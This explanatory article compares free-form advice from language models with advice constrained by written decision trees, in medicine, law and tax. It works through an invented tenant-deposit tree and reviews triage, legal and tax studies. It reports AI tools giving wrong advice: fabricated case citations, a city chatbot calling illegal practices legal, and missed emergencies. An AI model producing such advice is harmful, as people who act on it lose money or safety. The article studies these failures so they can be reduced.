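# Constraining language models with explicit decision trees for high-stakes advice

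## What does it mean to constrain a language model with a decision tree?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text a person gives it. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people now ask them questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or an accountant. Usually the model determines the whole reply, including any follow-up questions, which facts count, and what the person should do. This is free-form advice, meaning that no external rules determine the questions or conclusions.

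Constraining the model with a decision tree takes part of that work away from it. A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion. People write the tree in advance, and anyone can read it before it is used. In a constrained system, explicit rules like these fix the questions, the conclusion or both, and the model handles the language. Designs differ in how much they leave to the model.

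Some older tools work on the same principle without a language model. A guided interview is a program that asks a person the questions in a decision tree and returns a result or a completed form. Income-tax software is the most familiar example. A checklist is simpler, because someone works through every item in a fixed order whatever the answers are. A guided interview usually runs on a rule engine, which is ordinary software that applies written rules to facts and always gives the same result for the same facts. Programmers build the rule engines that calculate American tax returns by translating the tax authorities' rules from English into code, according to *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test of language models on tax returns.

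### What makes advice high-stakes

Advice is high-stakes when errors are costly, hard to reverse, and hard for the person advised to detect. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where errors are costly and hard to reverse. A wrong entry can lead to a rejection or a missed deadline, and an applicant typically cannot correct a form after submitting it. Much medical, legal and tax advice carries similar risks, and the person advised often has more to lose.

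Mistakes in high-stakes advice can be hard to detect. A programmer who gets bad code from a language model will often find out when the code crashes, but a tenant who is wrongly told that the landlord may keep the deposit goes without the money and may never discover the mistake. Most people who could check the answer wouldn't have needed to ask. A written decision tree is appealing in large part because a housing lawyer can check it once on behalf of tenants who can't.

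### An invented example: the deposit tree

The tree below decides whether a tenant can reclaim a deposit. It is invented, and it is not the law of any country.

| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did you pay the landlord a deposit? | Go to question 2 | **Nothing to reclaim** |
| 2 | Did you hand back the keys more than 30 days ago? | Go to question 3 | **Wait** until 30 days have passed, then start again |
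| 3 | Did the landlord send you a written list of deductions within 30 days of getting the keys? | Go to question 4 | **Reclaim the whole deposit** |
| 4 | Did you agree to those deductions in writing? | **Reclaim the deposit less the deductions** | Go to question 5 |
| 5 | Is the damage on the list worse than fair wear and tear? | **Reclaim the deposit less the deductions** | **Reclaim the whole deposit** |

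Each question also has a third possible answer, *unknown*, for when the available facts do not settle it. The system then asks the tenant. If the tenant cannot settle it either, the case ends in a hand-over to a qualified person, here a housing adviser.

Suppose a tenant writes in June, "I gave the keys back on 3 March and heard nothing until May, when he texted me about the carpet." The system uses a reading step to get answers from this message. A reading step is a model call that turns a person's words, or a document, into one of a fixed set of answers. The message does not mention paying a deposit, so the answer to question 1 is unknown. The system asks, and the tenant replies that it was £900. The model records a yes for question 2 and a no for question 3, since the tenant heard nothing for two months. The rules then return "reclaim the whole deposit".

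The system also keeps an execution trace, which lists the questions asked, the answers recorded and the branches taken. An adviser who reads this trace can object specifically to the answer to question 3. The tenant *heard* nothing, but the question is about what the landlord *sent*. A letter may have gone to the old flat, so the answer should have been recorded as "unknown".

The tree also has faults, such as having no branch for unpaid rent. A tenant who left owing a month's rent, and whose landlord listed only that debt, could answer no to question 5 and get the whole deposit back. Coverage is the share of real cases for which the tree contains a correct path, and this tenant's case is not one of them.

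### Rule-based advice before language models

The best-known early system of this sort is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on severe infections. It held about 450 rules and another thousand or so facts in tables. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the project's members, gives a rule from 1974. If a blood culture contains a gram-negative, rod-shaped, anaerobic organism that entered through the gut, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9, where 1 is certainty) that the organism is a bacteroides. The program started from a conclusion it might reach, found the rules leading to it, and asked the physician for whatever facts those rules still needed. Nobody drew these questions as a tree. A physician could type WHY to see the rule behind a question.

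MYCIN gave good advice. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that outside experts rated recommendations on a set of hard cases and disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's own infectious-disease specialists. Its builders had meant to test the program on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978.

Law looked easier because its rules are already written down. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated most of a 1981 statute on citizenship into rules of the form "A if B and C". Roughly, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and a parent was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months of 1983 without legal help. The complete Act came to about 500 rules. To determine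 whether a man called Peter was a citizen on a given date, the program prompted the user for facts such as when and where he was born and who his father was. On request, it displayed the chain of rules behind its answer. The paper also explains that each complete branch of a decision tree corresponds to one rule.

For much of the Act, the researchers relied on the closed-world assumption, the convention that anything not stated counts as false. This works well for exceptions, because it is natural to assume that an exception doesn't apply if nobody can show that it does. But the Act also makes an abandoned newborn a citizen *unless the contrary is shown*. Under the closed-world assumption, the program concludes that a baby's unknown parents did not qualify, and so fails to find the baby a citizen, which is the opposite of what the Act intends. Sergot and colleagues solved the problem by having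 the program ask the user directly about the negative fact. Anyone building a constrained system can still make this mistake, for example by recording a no at question 3 of the deposit tree when the tenant merely heard nothing.

Meanwhile, rules had begun to reach the public by telephone. In the 1970s the American physician Barton Schmitt wrote protocols that nurses could use to triage patients, or sort them by how urgently they need care, when parents called. Schmitt told Peter Lyle DeHaan of the trade magazine *AnswerStat* in 2003 that medical publishers all rejected the collection, mainly because they thought it "heresy" for nurses to triage calls. The book came out in 1980, and work on a software version began in 1994. Schmitt said he wanted to prevent under-triage, which is recommending less urgent care than the case needs, in every urgent case. He also wanted to keep over-triage, which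 is recommending more urgent care than the case needs, low. Any such system has to trade these two errors against each other. *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, a study of American tools for patients, reports that 95% of the country's nurse call centres use the protocols, which Schmitt now maintains with David Thompson.

The Mayo Clinic built its own software for telephone triage nurses. It had 140 symptom algorithms, some with several hundred questions, according to *Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation*. The nurse picked the algorithm for the caller's most urgent symptom, and the software then presented questions in groups, with each group depending on the answers so far.

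Tax software took the same form in the late 1980s. The magazine *Compute!* (1993) credited Daniel Caine, of the program TaxCut, with "virtually" inventing the tax interview in 1987, and praised his "question tree" for asking only the questions that earlier answers made necessary. *Tax Knowledge Graph for a Smarter and More Personalized TurboTax* (2020) describes a later version of this approach, in which tax experts define the logic and an engine calculates the return, checks for missing information and generates explanations for the user.

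### Two weaknesses that lasted

Rules take a lot of work to write. MYCIN's builders called the transfer of knowledge from experts into rules "the critical bottleneck". A specialist told a "knowledge engineer" which rules to add or change, and the engineer made the changes and re-ran old cases. If any of those came out differently, the two talked again. If not, the specialist tried new cases until another problem turned up, and they repeated the process.

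Sergot and colleagues thought that statutes avoid this problem almost entirely, since nobody has to elicit the knowledge from an expert. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect law and tax to suit decision trees better than medicine does. But the Act was still hard to encode, because its later sections kept forcing changes to rules written for earlier ones. For instance, a child could become legitimate when its parents married, so "parent" had to become "parent on a given date" in every rule that used the word. They found that once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck". *TaxCalcBench* likewise attributes the difficulty of tax engines to the number of rules and the connections between them.

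The other weakness is that people do not describe their situations in the rules' terms. MYCIN usually asked 50 or 60 questions, and a physician who already knew the key fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. When the researchers tried letting physicians type in a description of the patient, most of the facts the program extracted were correct, but it missed many others. MYCIN could also accept impossible answers, as it did when the computer scientist John McCarthy mischievously told it that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid.

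The gap is wider for patients and tenants than it was for physicians. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* describes a recent attempt to close it by rewording. Emergency physicians turned the flowcharts that hospital staff use into plain yes/no questions for patients. They did this for 11 common complaints and left out those that patients struggle to describe, so the patient version covers fewer complaints than the original flowcharts.

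The old systems that thrived had help translating people's circumstances into answers the rules could use. In telephone triage, a nurse listened to descriptions like "he's been funny since lunch" and worked out which box to tick. In tax, employers and banks had already put much of the taxpayer's financial information for the year into numbered boxes. MYCIN had neither advantage. This doesn't prove that the lack of help held MYCIN back, since it had other troubles, including the cost of the computers it needed. But it suggests that somebody or something has to interpret the situation before the rules can be applied, and that until recently only people could do this well.

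### What a language model seems to add

Language models are good at this kind of reading. For example, they can find the date a tenant returned the keys in a rambling message. In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) observe that ordinary decision trees are easy to audit but need tabular data, so they put a yes-or-no question in plain English at each branching point and have a language model answer it from a patient's own description of the symptoms. An algorithm learns these questions from labelled examples, so the work bears on how well models read, not on the quality of experts' rules.

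A model can also translate in the other direction. In *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications*, Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025) argue that rule-based legal systems are transparent in principle but hard for laypeople to follow and costly to update. They use a language model to turn one such system's output from code into an explanation that a non-lawyer can read.

Writing the rules may also take less work. A model that can read a statute or a clinical guideline can draft a tree from it, though someone who knows the field must still check the draft. Billi and colleagues cite earlier work that used generative AI to extract traffic rules from court decisions.

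It isn't clear that either remedy works. The nurse who ticked the box was a trained person with a duty to the caller. Giving her job to a language model makes a system meant to limit the model's judgement depend on that judgement again, as the example of the letter on the mat shows. We therefore need evidence to tell whether a constrained system gives better advice than the same model without constraints.

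### Four measures for the comparison

Accuracy is the obvious measure, and it has to be measured from the person's own words to the final conclusion. A rule engine that always reaches the right conclusion from the facts it receives is little use to a tenant whose facts were entered incorrectly.

Verifiability means that someone other than the system can check the advice and the grounds for it. With the deposit tree, a lawyer can check all five questions before any tenant uses them, and an adviser can check the trace afterwards. With free-form advice, the adviser has only the reply and whatever reasons the model gives for it.

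An unconstrained model tends to cover more situations than a decision tree. It will attempt an answer about unpaid rent, a joint tenancy or a landlord who has died, while the tree can handle these only if the people who wrote it anticipated each one.

Two systems can be wrong equally often but fail in very different ways. The deposit tree's gap on unpaid rent will mislead tenants in the same position in the same way until someone notices and adds a question. A free-form model might advise the first of those tenants correctly and the second incorrectly because the second told the story in a different order, and no one could fix that error by correcting a line in a document.

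## How reliable is free-form advice from language models?

Advice from a language model can be wrong because the model gets the law or the medicine wrong, misapplies a correct rule, or never obtains a fact that matters. In the deposit example, the model might say that landlords have 60 days to send a list of deductions, when the limit is 30. It might use the correct limit but miscount from 3 March. Or it might never ask whether a letter went to the old flat. A decision tree affects each of these errors differently, so a single accuracy figure doesn't help much in deciding whether to use one. Most tests also supply every relevant fact at the start, so they cannot detect a failure to ask.

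### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 9–11 January, when it apparently ran on a small model called gpt-5-mini (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with laboratory results and vital signs and one without. The team varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played the symptoms down, and whether something made it hard to get care. In each of the resulting 960 responses, the tool had to choose one of four recommendations: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

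Half of the responses were to cases with a single correct answer, and the tool got 66% of these right. It over-triaged 25% and under-triaged 9%. It did best in the middle of the scale, getting 93% right when the patient needed to see a doctor within weeks. It was right only 35% of the time when the patient could safely stay at home, and 48% of the time in emergencies.

The emergency figure, which attracted the most attention, comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. In separate textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), it recommended the emergency department all 128 times.

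In the asthma answers, the tool seems to have applied a rule badly. One version of the message included a raised carbon dioxide level and a much reduced peak flow, which Ramaswamy and colleagues take as signs of impending respiratory failure. The tool still reassured the patient, typically because they could speak in full sentences.

ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent in a case where consistency should be easy. The patient had thoughts of suicide and had identified a method. The tool displayed its crisis message in all 16 runs that described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included laboratory results and vital signs.

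Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test's setup accounts for much of the emergency figure. The original prompt told the tool to use only the information in the message, and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question. The researchers gave the same 60 basic vignettes to six other models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompt, these models under-triaged emergencies in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might put them and let the models answer in prose, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when they asked for a single letter in reply to the same rewritten messages.

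The 50% figure makes the prose answers look more alarming than they were. Every answer counted as under-triage told the patient to get seen soon, typically that day, which the scoring treated as "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the prose answers made the urgency depend on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a question. The physician who audited the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly belonged in the emergency department.

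It would therefore be a mistake to say that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their criticism doesn't account for the over-triage. When it had no laboratory results, the tool recommended seeing a doctor to 95% of the patients who could have stayed at home. Such advice rarely endangers patients, but it makes waiting rooms more crowded.

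### When a member of the public asks the questions

A patient's own account is usually less complete than a vignette. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this matters. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 UK adults to act out one or two of ten medical scenarios. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

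The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time when given the full scenario directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care but worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds were 1.76 times as high.

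Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out important details. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but many people who saw the right answer did not use it. The models typically offered two or more possibilities, most of them wrong, and people were bad at choosing between them.

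Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two participants sent the model very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

These are old models, and current ones would surely do better on the scenarios alone, but it is harder to predict whether people would do better using them. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores by scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants, so finding out whether a newer model has fixed the problem will require testing it with people.

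How a person presents a problem can change a model's advice even when the model has the relevant knowledge. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) reported on 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. They wrote 19 cases in three voices: the patient's clinician, a relative, and the patient. Only one drug, lisdexamfetamine, is approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models named it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients.

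Part of this gap may be due to the wording, because the clinician's version always named the diagnosis and the patient's version often did not. But a lack of knowledge can't explain the whole gap. Twenty of the models never suggested the drug to patients in answer to the open question, yet when asked to rate it for the patient's version of the case, they gave it an average of +2.2 on a scale from -3 to +3. A patient who did not know to ask about medication would probably not have heard of the drug from these models.

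Experts disagree about what to recommend in many of these cases, so the audit has no answer key and gives no accuracy figure. Some findings are reassuring. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a class of sedative that can cause dependence) for anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said the drug was not a first choice. For a person under ordinary stress, the models rated doing nothing as the best or joint-best option 93% of the time.

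### Where models have helped in medicine

The most encouraging result comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool Penda built on GPT-4o. The tool ran in the background while a clinician filled in the patient's record, and it showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it found a problem with the diagnosis or treatment. The clinician could ignore the signal.

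The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025 and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. OpenAI took part in the research, so it had an interest in the outcome, but unlike the other medical studies here, this one provides evidence from real clinics with real patients.

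The same model, GPT-4o, did not help members of the public in Bean and colleagues' study. The obvious difference is that at Penda a clinician had already examined and questioned the patient and written down the answers, and then judged whether the model's objection made sense. Checking a trained person's record is much easier than advising someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

Scores on health benchmarks have risen quickly too. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o scored 32%, and o3, released a year after GPT-4o, scored 60%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that instructions can also help. They told GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. Its triage accuracy reached 90%, though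 they ran this test only once.

Models do less well on harder tests. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) measures how well models reproduce the findings of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. In the September 2026 round, which used 185 recent reviews, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of its statements were right with how many of the reviews' findings it recovered. The next best scored 0.324. Few patients need a model to do this, but the low scores are a reason not to assume that the models' medical knowledge is now close to complete.

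### Invented cases and bad legal advice

In law, the best-known failure is the invented citation. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has since collected hundreds of court decisions about such filings in a public database. The database shows that the problem has persisted, but it doesn't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain correct or unchecked citations.

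Legal publishers responded with tools that search a database of real law before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on just over 200 questions, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in more than 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4, without access to a legal database, in 43%.

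Language models that search real legal sources invent fewer cases, but a real case can still mislead. Lexis+ AI answered one question with the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, from a case that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A tenant or small business owner who looked up the case would find that it exists, and might well believe the answer.

The tools in that study are now more than two years old, and there are signs of improvement. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialist products with lawyers on legal research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The questions were the sort one lawyer might put to another, so the results are weak evidence of how well these products would advise a tenant who does not know which facts to mention.

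New York City's MyCity chatbot is a clear public example of unreliable advice. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using information from more than 2,000 of its own web pages. In March 2024, Colin Lecher of the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told users that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three are generally illegal in New York. The city added stronger warnings and left the chatbot online.

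The journalists were looking for mistakes, so their findings don't show how often MyCity was wrong. But these three questions were simple and had settled answers, and the city that ran the chatbot was responsible for enforcing some of the rules it misstated. The chatbot also had all the facts about the business that it needed. A page of fixed answers would have done better on all three questions.

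### What counts as a correct tax return

Tax is the easiest of the three fields to score, because a return has one right answer. *TaxCalcBench* contains data for 51 invented taxpayers, with everything needed to complete each return already collected and labelled. The model fills in Form 1040, the main American income-tax form, and the test compares the form's most important lines with the output of a conventional tax engine. A return is correct under the strict measure only if all those lines match exactly. The lenient measure allows each line to be off by up to $5. Separate scores give the share of lines that are right.

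The strict measure is harsh, but the tax authorities expect exact figures. One example shows why near misses are so common. A taxpayer filing as head of household had a taxable income of $26,000. Claude Opus 4 applied the published rates (10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the rest) and got $2,789. The official instructions require anyone with an income under $100,000 to look the tax up in a table, where the tax is the same for all incomes within a $50 band. The table gives $2,792. Either the model had not learned that the table was required, or it failed to apply that rule.

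Other mistakes were worse because they caused more mistakes further down the form. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated a health insurance credit using a poverty threshold of $15,060 instead of the required $14,580. This is how Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of July 2025, could get 81% of lines right but only 32% of returns.

Those scores are out of date. In October 2026, *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reported results for newer models on the benchmark's 2025 tax returns. The table shows the share of returns each model got right when it worked them out directly.

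| Model | Strict, no web search | Strict, with web search | Lenient, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 64% |

The tax year changed, so the scores are not strictly comparable with those of 2025. Web search raised GPT-6's score by 28 percentage points without changing how well the model calculates, so much of the shortfall must have come from not knowing the current rules. Congress changes these rules every few years. For instance, the limit on deducting state and local taxes rose to $40,000 for 2025. Even with web search, more than a fifth of GPT-6's returns were wrong by more than $5 on some line.

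*TaxCalcBench* assumes that somebody has already gathered the taxpayer's information. In each of the 55 cases in Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab*, the model receives only some of the facts and must get the rest from a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of cases, the best result of the nine models tested. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome most often, in 81.8% of cases. *TaxLab* reports errors by tax topic, so we can't tell how many occurred because the model failed to ask a question. Judging by the patients in Bean and colleagues' study, real taxpayers may also be less helpful than simulated ones.

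Results are similar for professional work. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) sets 193 research questions, mostly about corporate tax, and gives models tools to search for the law. In September 2026 the top model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77.64% with partial credit, but met every requirement in only 49.22% of its answers. Models did best at calculations, with a top score of 88%, and worse at deciding which rules and rulings apply, with a top score of 71%.

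One question in that test asked how tax credits for partners in a business work in New York and California. Eleven of the 18 models failed the same essential requirement, about partners who receive credits from more than one business. Different models can share the same gap, and asking a second model would often not have exposed it. This weakens the first section's contrast between the repeated errors of a tree and the scattered errors of free-form advice.

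### Which errors could a tree remedy?

A tree should remedy wrong knowledge more reliably than other errors, because experts can read the rules before anyone relies on them. A housing lawyer reviewing a tree for New York landlords would notice if it allowed them to reject vouchers. The poverty threshold is one number in a file, so it is easy to check. But web search also corrects some wrong knowledge, as GPT-6's tax scores show, without anyone having to write rules. A tree can also be out of date. If nobody had updated its abortion branch after 2022, it would have made the same mistake as Lexis+ AI for everyone who asked.

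How well a decision tree prevents wrong application depends largely on the rule. A rule engine will look up the right row of the tax table every time, and it can display a crisis message whenever someone reports a suicide method, whatever laboratory results they add. Nothing in the asthma case is this mechanical. A tree could send everyone with that carbon dioxide level to the emergency department. This would treat identical patients identically, but whether it treated them correctly would depend on the threshold, and the audit of the asthma answers suggests that physicians disagree about it. Writing the threshold down is useful because it makes the disagreement visible before a patient is involved, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

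A tree could also help with missing facts. A patient may not know that it matters how suddenly a headache began, and a free-form model may not prompt for this detail. A tree that contains the question ensures that the patient is asked, unless the answer is already recorded. This is probably the best argument for a tree in medicine, because participants and models in Bean and colleagues' study did badly together at obtaining the facts. The benefit depends on whoever wrote the tree having thought of the question, on patients understanding it, and on the reading step recording the answer properly. A free-form model can at least follow up on something unexpected that a patient mentions.

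Bean and colleagues also found that many participants had the right condition on the screen but left it out of their answer, a problem that none of these remedies addresses directly. A tree would give them one conclusion instead of the several possibilities the models offered. That might make the advice easier to follow, even when it is wrong.

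## How is the work divided between the model and the rules?

A language model may not follow a decision tree it has been given. Even with all five deposit questions in its prompt, it can still skip the one about the landlord's list, or answer it without asking the user. Whether a tree prevents missed questions and misapplied rules therefore depends on which part of the system asks the questions and which part applies the rules.

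The usual aim is to give each part the work it does well. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a deliberate split in which models handle the variety of natural language and formal rules do the reasoning. Designers divide the work in different ways, and the table lists five designs, ordered roughly from the least control by the rules to the most. "Propose and check" doesn't fit this order well because its rules can only reject what the model suggests.

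| Design | Who picks the next question | Who decides the outcome | What the system records | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | The model | The model | The reply and any reasons the model gives | One per reply |
| Model-walked tree | The model | The model | The path, as the model reports it | One long call, or about 20 with a team of models |
| Steered interview | The rules | The rules | Every question, answer, verdict and branch | Two per attempt at a question |
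| Extract and execute | Nobody, because the model reads all the facts at once | The rules | The extracted facts and the path | Two or three per case |
| Propose and check | The model | The model, unless the rules refuse | The proposal and any rule it broke | One per proposal |

Strictly speaking, rules in the prompt and a model-walked tree still produce free-form advice, because nothing outside the model enforces the rules.

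### When the rules are only text

The simplest design is to paste the rules into the prompt. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built a version of this in *ALLMTS* to compare with their own triage system. They gave the model the full text of a guideline for telephone nurses and had it pick one of the guideline's recommendations in a single call. The model did not have to answer the guideline's questions one by one, so nobody could see which ones it had considered.

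In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) call this design "Prose Policy" and list it as a failure. They argue that nobody can test such a policy, review a change to it against cases, or tell which sentence an answer followed. The first criticism seems too harsh, since a developer can run test cases through a prompt as through any other software, although passing them is weaker evidence because the model may treat the next case differently. They also concede that a model alone is often good enough when there are few rules, and the deposit tree has only five questions.

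In a model-walked tree, the model must write out its path before it gives a conclusion. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with trees in which each decision point concerns a single clinical variable or threshold. The model receives a patient's record and the relevant guideline, works out the path step by step, and then states a recommendation. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the test with a single model, which needed one call per case. They also ran it with MedAgents, which has copies of a model discuss the case as specialists and needed about 20 calls.

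A written path is easier to check than an answer alone. But the model wrote the path, and it could have reached a conclusion first and then generated a path to match.

### A steered interview, turn by turn

In a steered interview, the rules determine every question. Handschuh and colleagues call this pattern "Rules Steer the Model" and use two model calls for each attempt at a question. In the first, a dialogue model puts the question into suitable words. In the second, a judge model classifies the reply as "answered", "not answered" or "unclear" and gives a reason. The rules then determine whether to move on, ask again or hand the case over.

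The invented tenant gave back the keys on 3 March. In this example, the interview happens on 10 June, the rules allow two attempts at each question, and the judge also notes any yes, no or date the tenant has given.

The rules start at question 1, so the dialogue model asks whether the tenant paid a deposit. The tenant says, "Yes, £900." The judge marks the question as answered, with a yes, and the rules move to question 2, about the keys. The tenant gives the date. The judge passes only "3 March" to the rule engine, which counts 99 days. That is more than 30, so the answer to question 2 is yes.

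Question 3 is whether the landlord sent a written list of deductions within 30 days. The tenant replies, "I heard nothing until May." The judge's written criterion requires the tenant to establish whether the landlord *sent* a list by any route. The judge returns "unclear" because the tenant has described only what arrived. The system records the answer as unknown. An unknown answer opens neither branch, and the tenant has used only one of the two attempts, so the rules select question 3 again.

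The dialogue model now receives the judge's reason along with the question, so it can ask something more useful instead of repeating itself. It asks whether the landlord could have posted a list to the old flat or emailed it. The tenant checks and replies, "Found an email in my junk folder, 20 March. He wants £140 for the carpet." The rule engine counts 17 days and records a yes.

Question 4 is whether the tenant agreed to the deductions in writing. The tenant replies, "I told him on the phone that it was fair enough." The judge notes a no, because a phone call is not writing. At question 5, the tenant describes the damage as an iron burn the size of a hand. The judge notes that this is worse than fair wear and tear, and the rules end the interview with "reclaim the deposit less the deductions", which comes to £760.

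The execution trace looks like this:

| Question | Attempt | Tenant's words | Recorded answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deposit paid? | 1 | "Yes, £900" | Yes | Question 2 |
| 2. Keys back more than 30 days ago? | 1 | "3 March" | Yes (99 days) | Question 3 |
| 3. List sent within 30 days? | 1 | "I heard nothing until May" | **Unknown** (tenant described what arrived, not what the landlord sent) | Repeat question 3 |
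| 3. List sent within 30 days? | 2 | "Found an email in my junk folder, 20 March" | Yes (17 days) | Question 4 |
| 4. Agreed in writing? | 1 | "I told him on the phone that it was fair enough" | No (not in writing) | Question 5 |
| 5. Worse than fair wear and tear? | 1 | "An iron burn the size of my hand" | Yes | **Reclaim the deposit less the deductions** |

Six attempts took 12 model calls. For that price, the tenant avoids demanding the whole £900 from a landlord who can produce the email.

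The "next step" column is entirely mechanical, but the "recorded answer" column requires judgment. An iron burn is an easy case. If the carpet had only faded by the window, the judge's idea of fair wear and tear would have decided who got the £140. A more detailed criterion in the tree can narrow this discretion but can't remove it.

Handschuh and colleagues print a similar real run from an interview about university admissions. When asked which Master's programme they meant, the person replied "the Master". The judge returned "not answered" because the reply named neither of the two programmes, and the rules repeated the question. A second failure would have sent the person to an admissions officer. The judge uses the label "answered" rather than "yes" because someone might take "yes" to mean that the landlord sent a list, when it meant only that the tenant had answered. A judge can also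 return a verdict that contradicts the reason it gives, and the rules have to catch this.

The same design works on documents. In *CPGPrompt*, by Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), an engine follows a medical decision tree and sends the model one yes-or-no question at a time about a written case note, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache (a severe headache that peaks within seconds). A yes sends the patient to the emergency department, and a no leads to the next question. When a diagnosis requires a minimum number of features, such as two out of three for migraine, the model answers for each feature separately and the engine counts the yes answers. The engine logs every query, response and branch. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for imaging findings, in which the model answers only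 the questions along the selected path.

Follow-up questions can't get information from a document that doesn't contain it. If the note does not mention how quickly the headache began, asking the model again will not help.

### Thirteen patterns and five invariants

Handschuh and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of St. Gallen, drew most of their catalogue of patterns from applications of their own rule engine, FrameX. They build every pattern from four steps. A rule requests something from the model, the answer comes back as a dated record called a receipt, a rule accepts or rejects the receipt's contents, and, where necessary, a rule sends a question to a person. A separate program, not the engine, calls the model and writes the receipt.

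The examples in the table are invented to show what each pattern might do in a deposit system.

| Pattern | Possible use in a deposit system |
|---|---|
| Model as Sensor | The model reports the date in "gave the keys back on 3 March", and a rule accepts it if those words are in the message |
| Model as Author | The model drafts a branch for unpaid rent, and a lawyer adopts it after tests |
| Model as Translator | The model turns "can I get my money back?" into a query, and the result into a sentence |
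| Model Selects, Rules Write | The model picks the relevant paragraph of the law, and the software prints it word for word |
| Model Proposes, Rules Dispose | The model drafts a demand to the landlord, and a rule blocks it if the 30 days are not up |
| Rules Steer the Model | The rules choose each question, as in the interview above |
| Critique and Repair | The software returns a faulty reply to the model with the fault named, a limited number of times |
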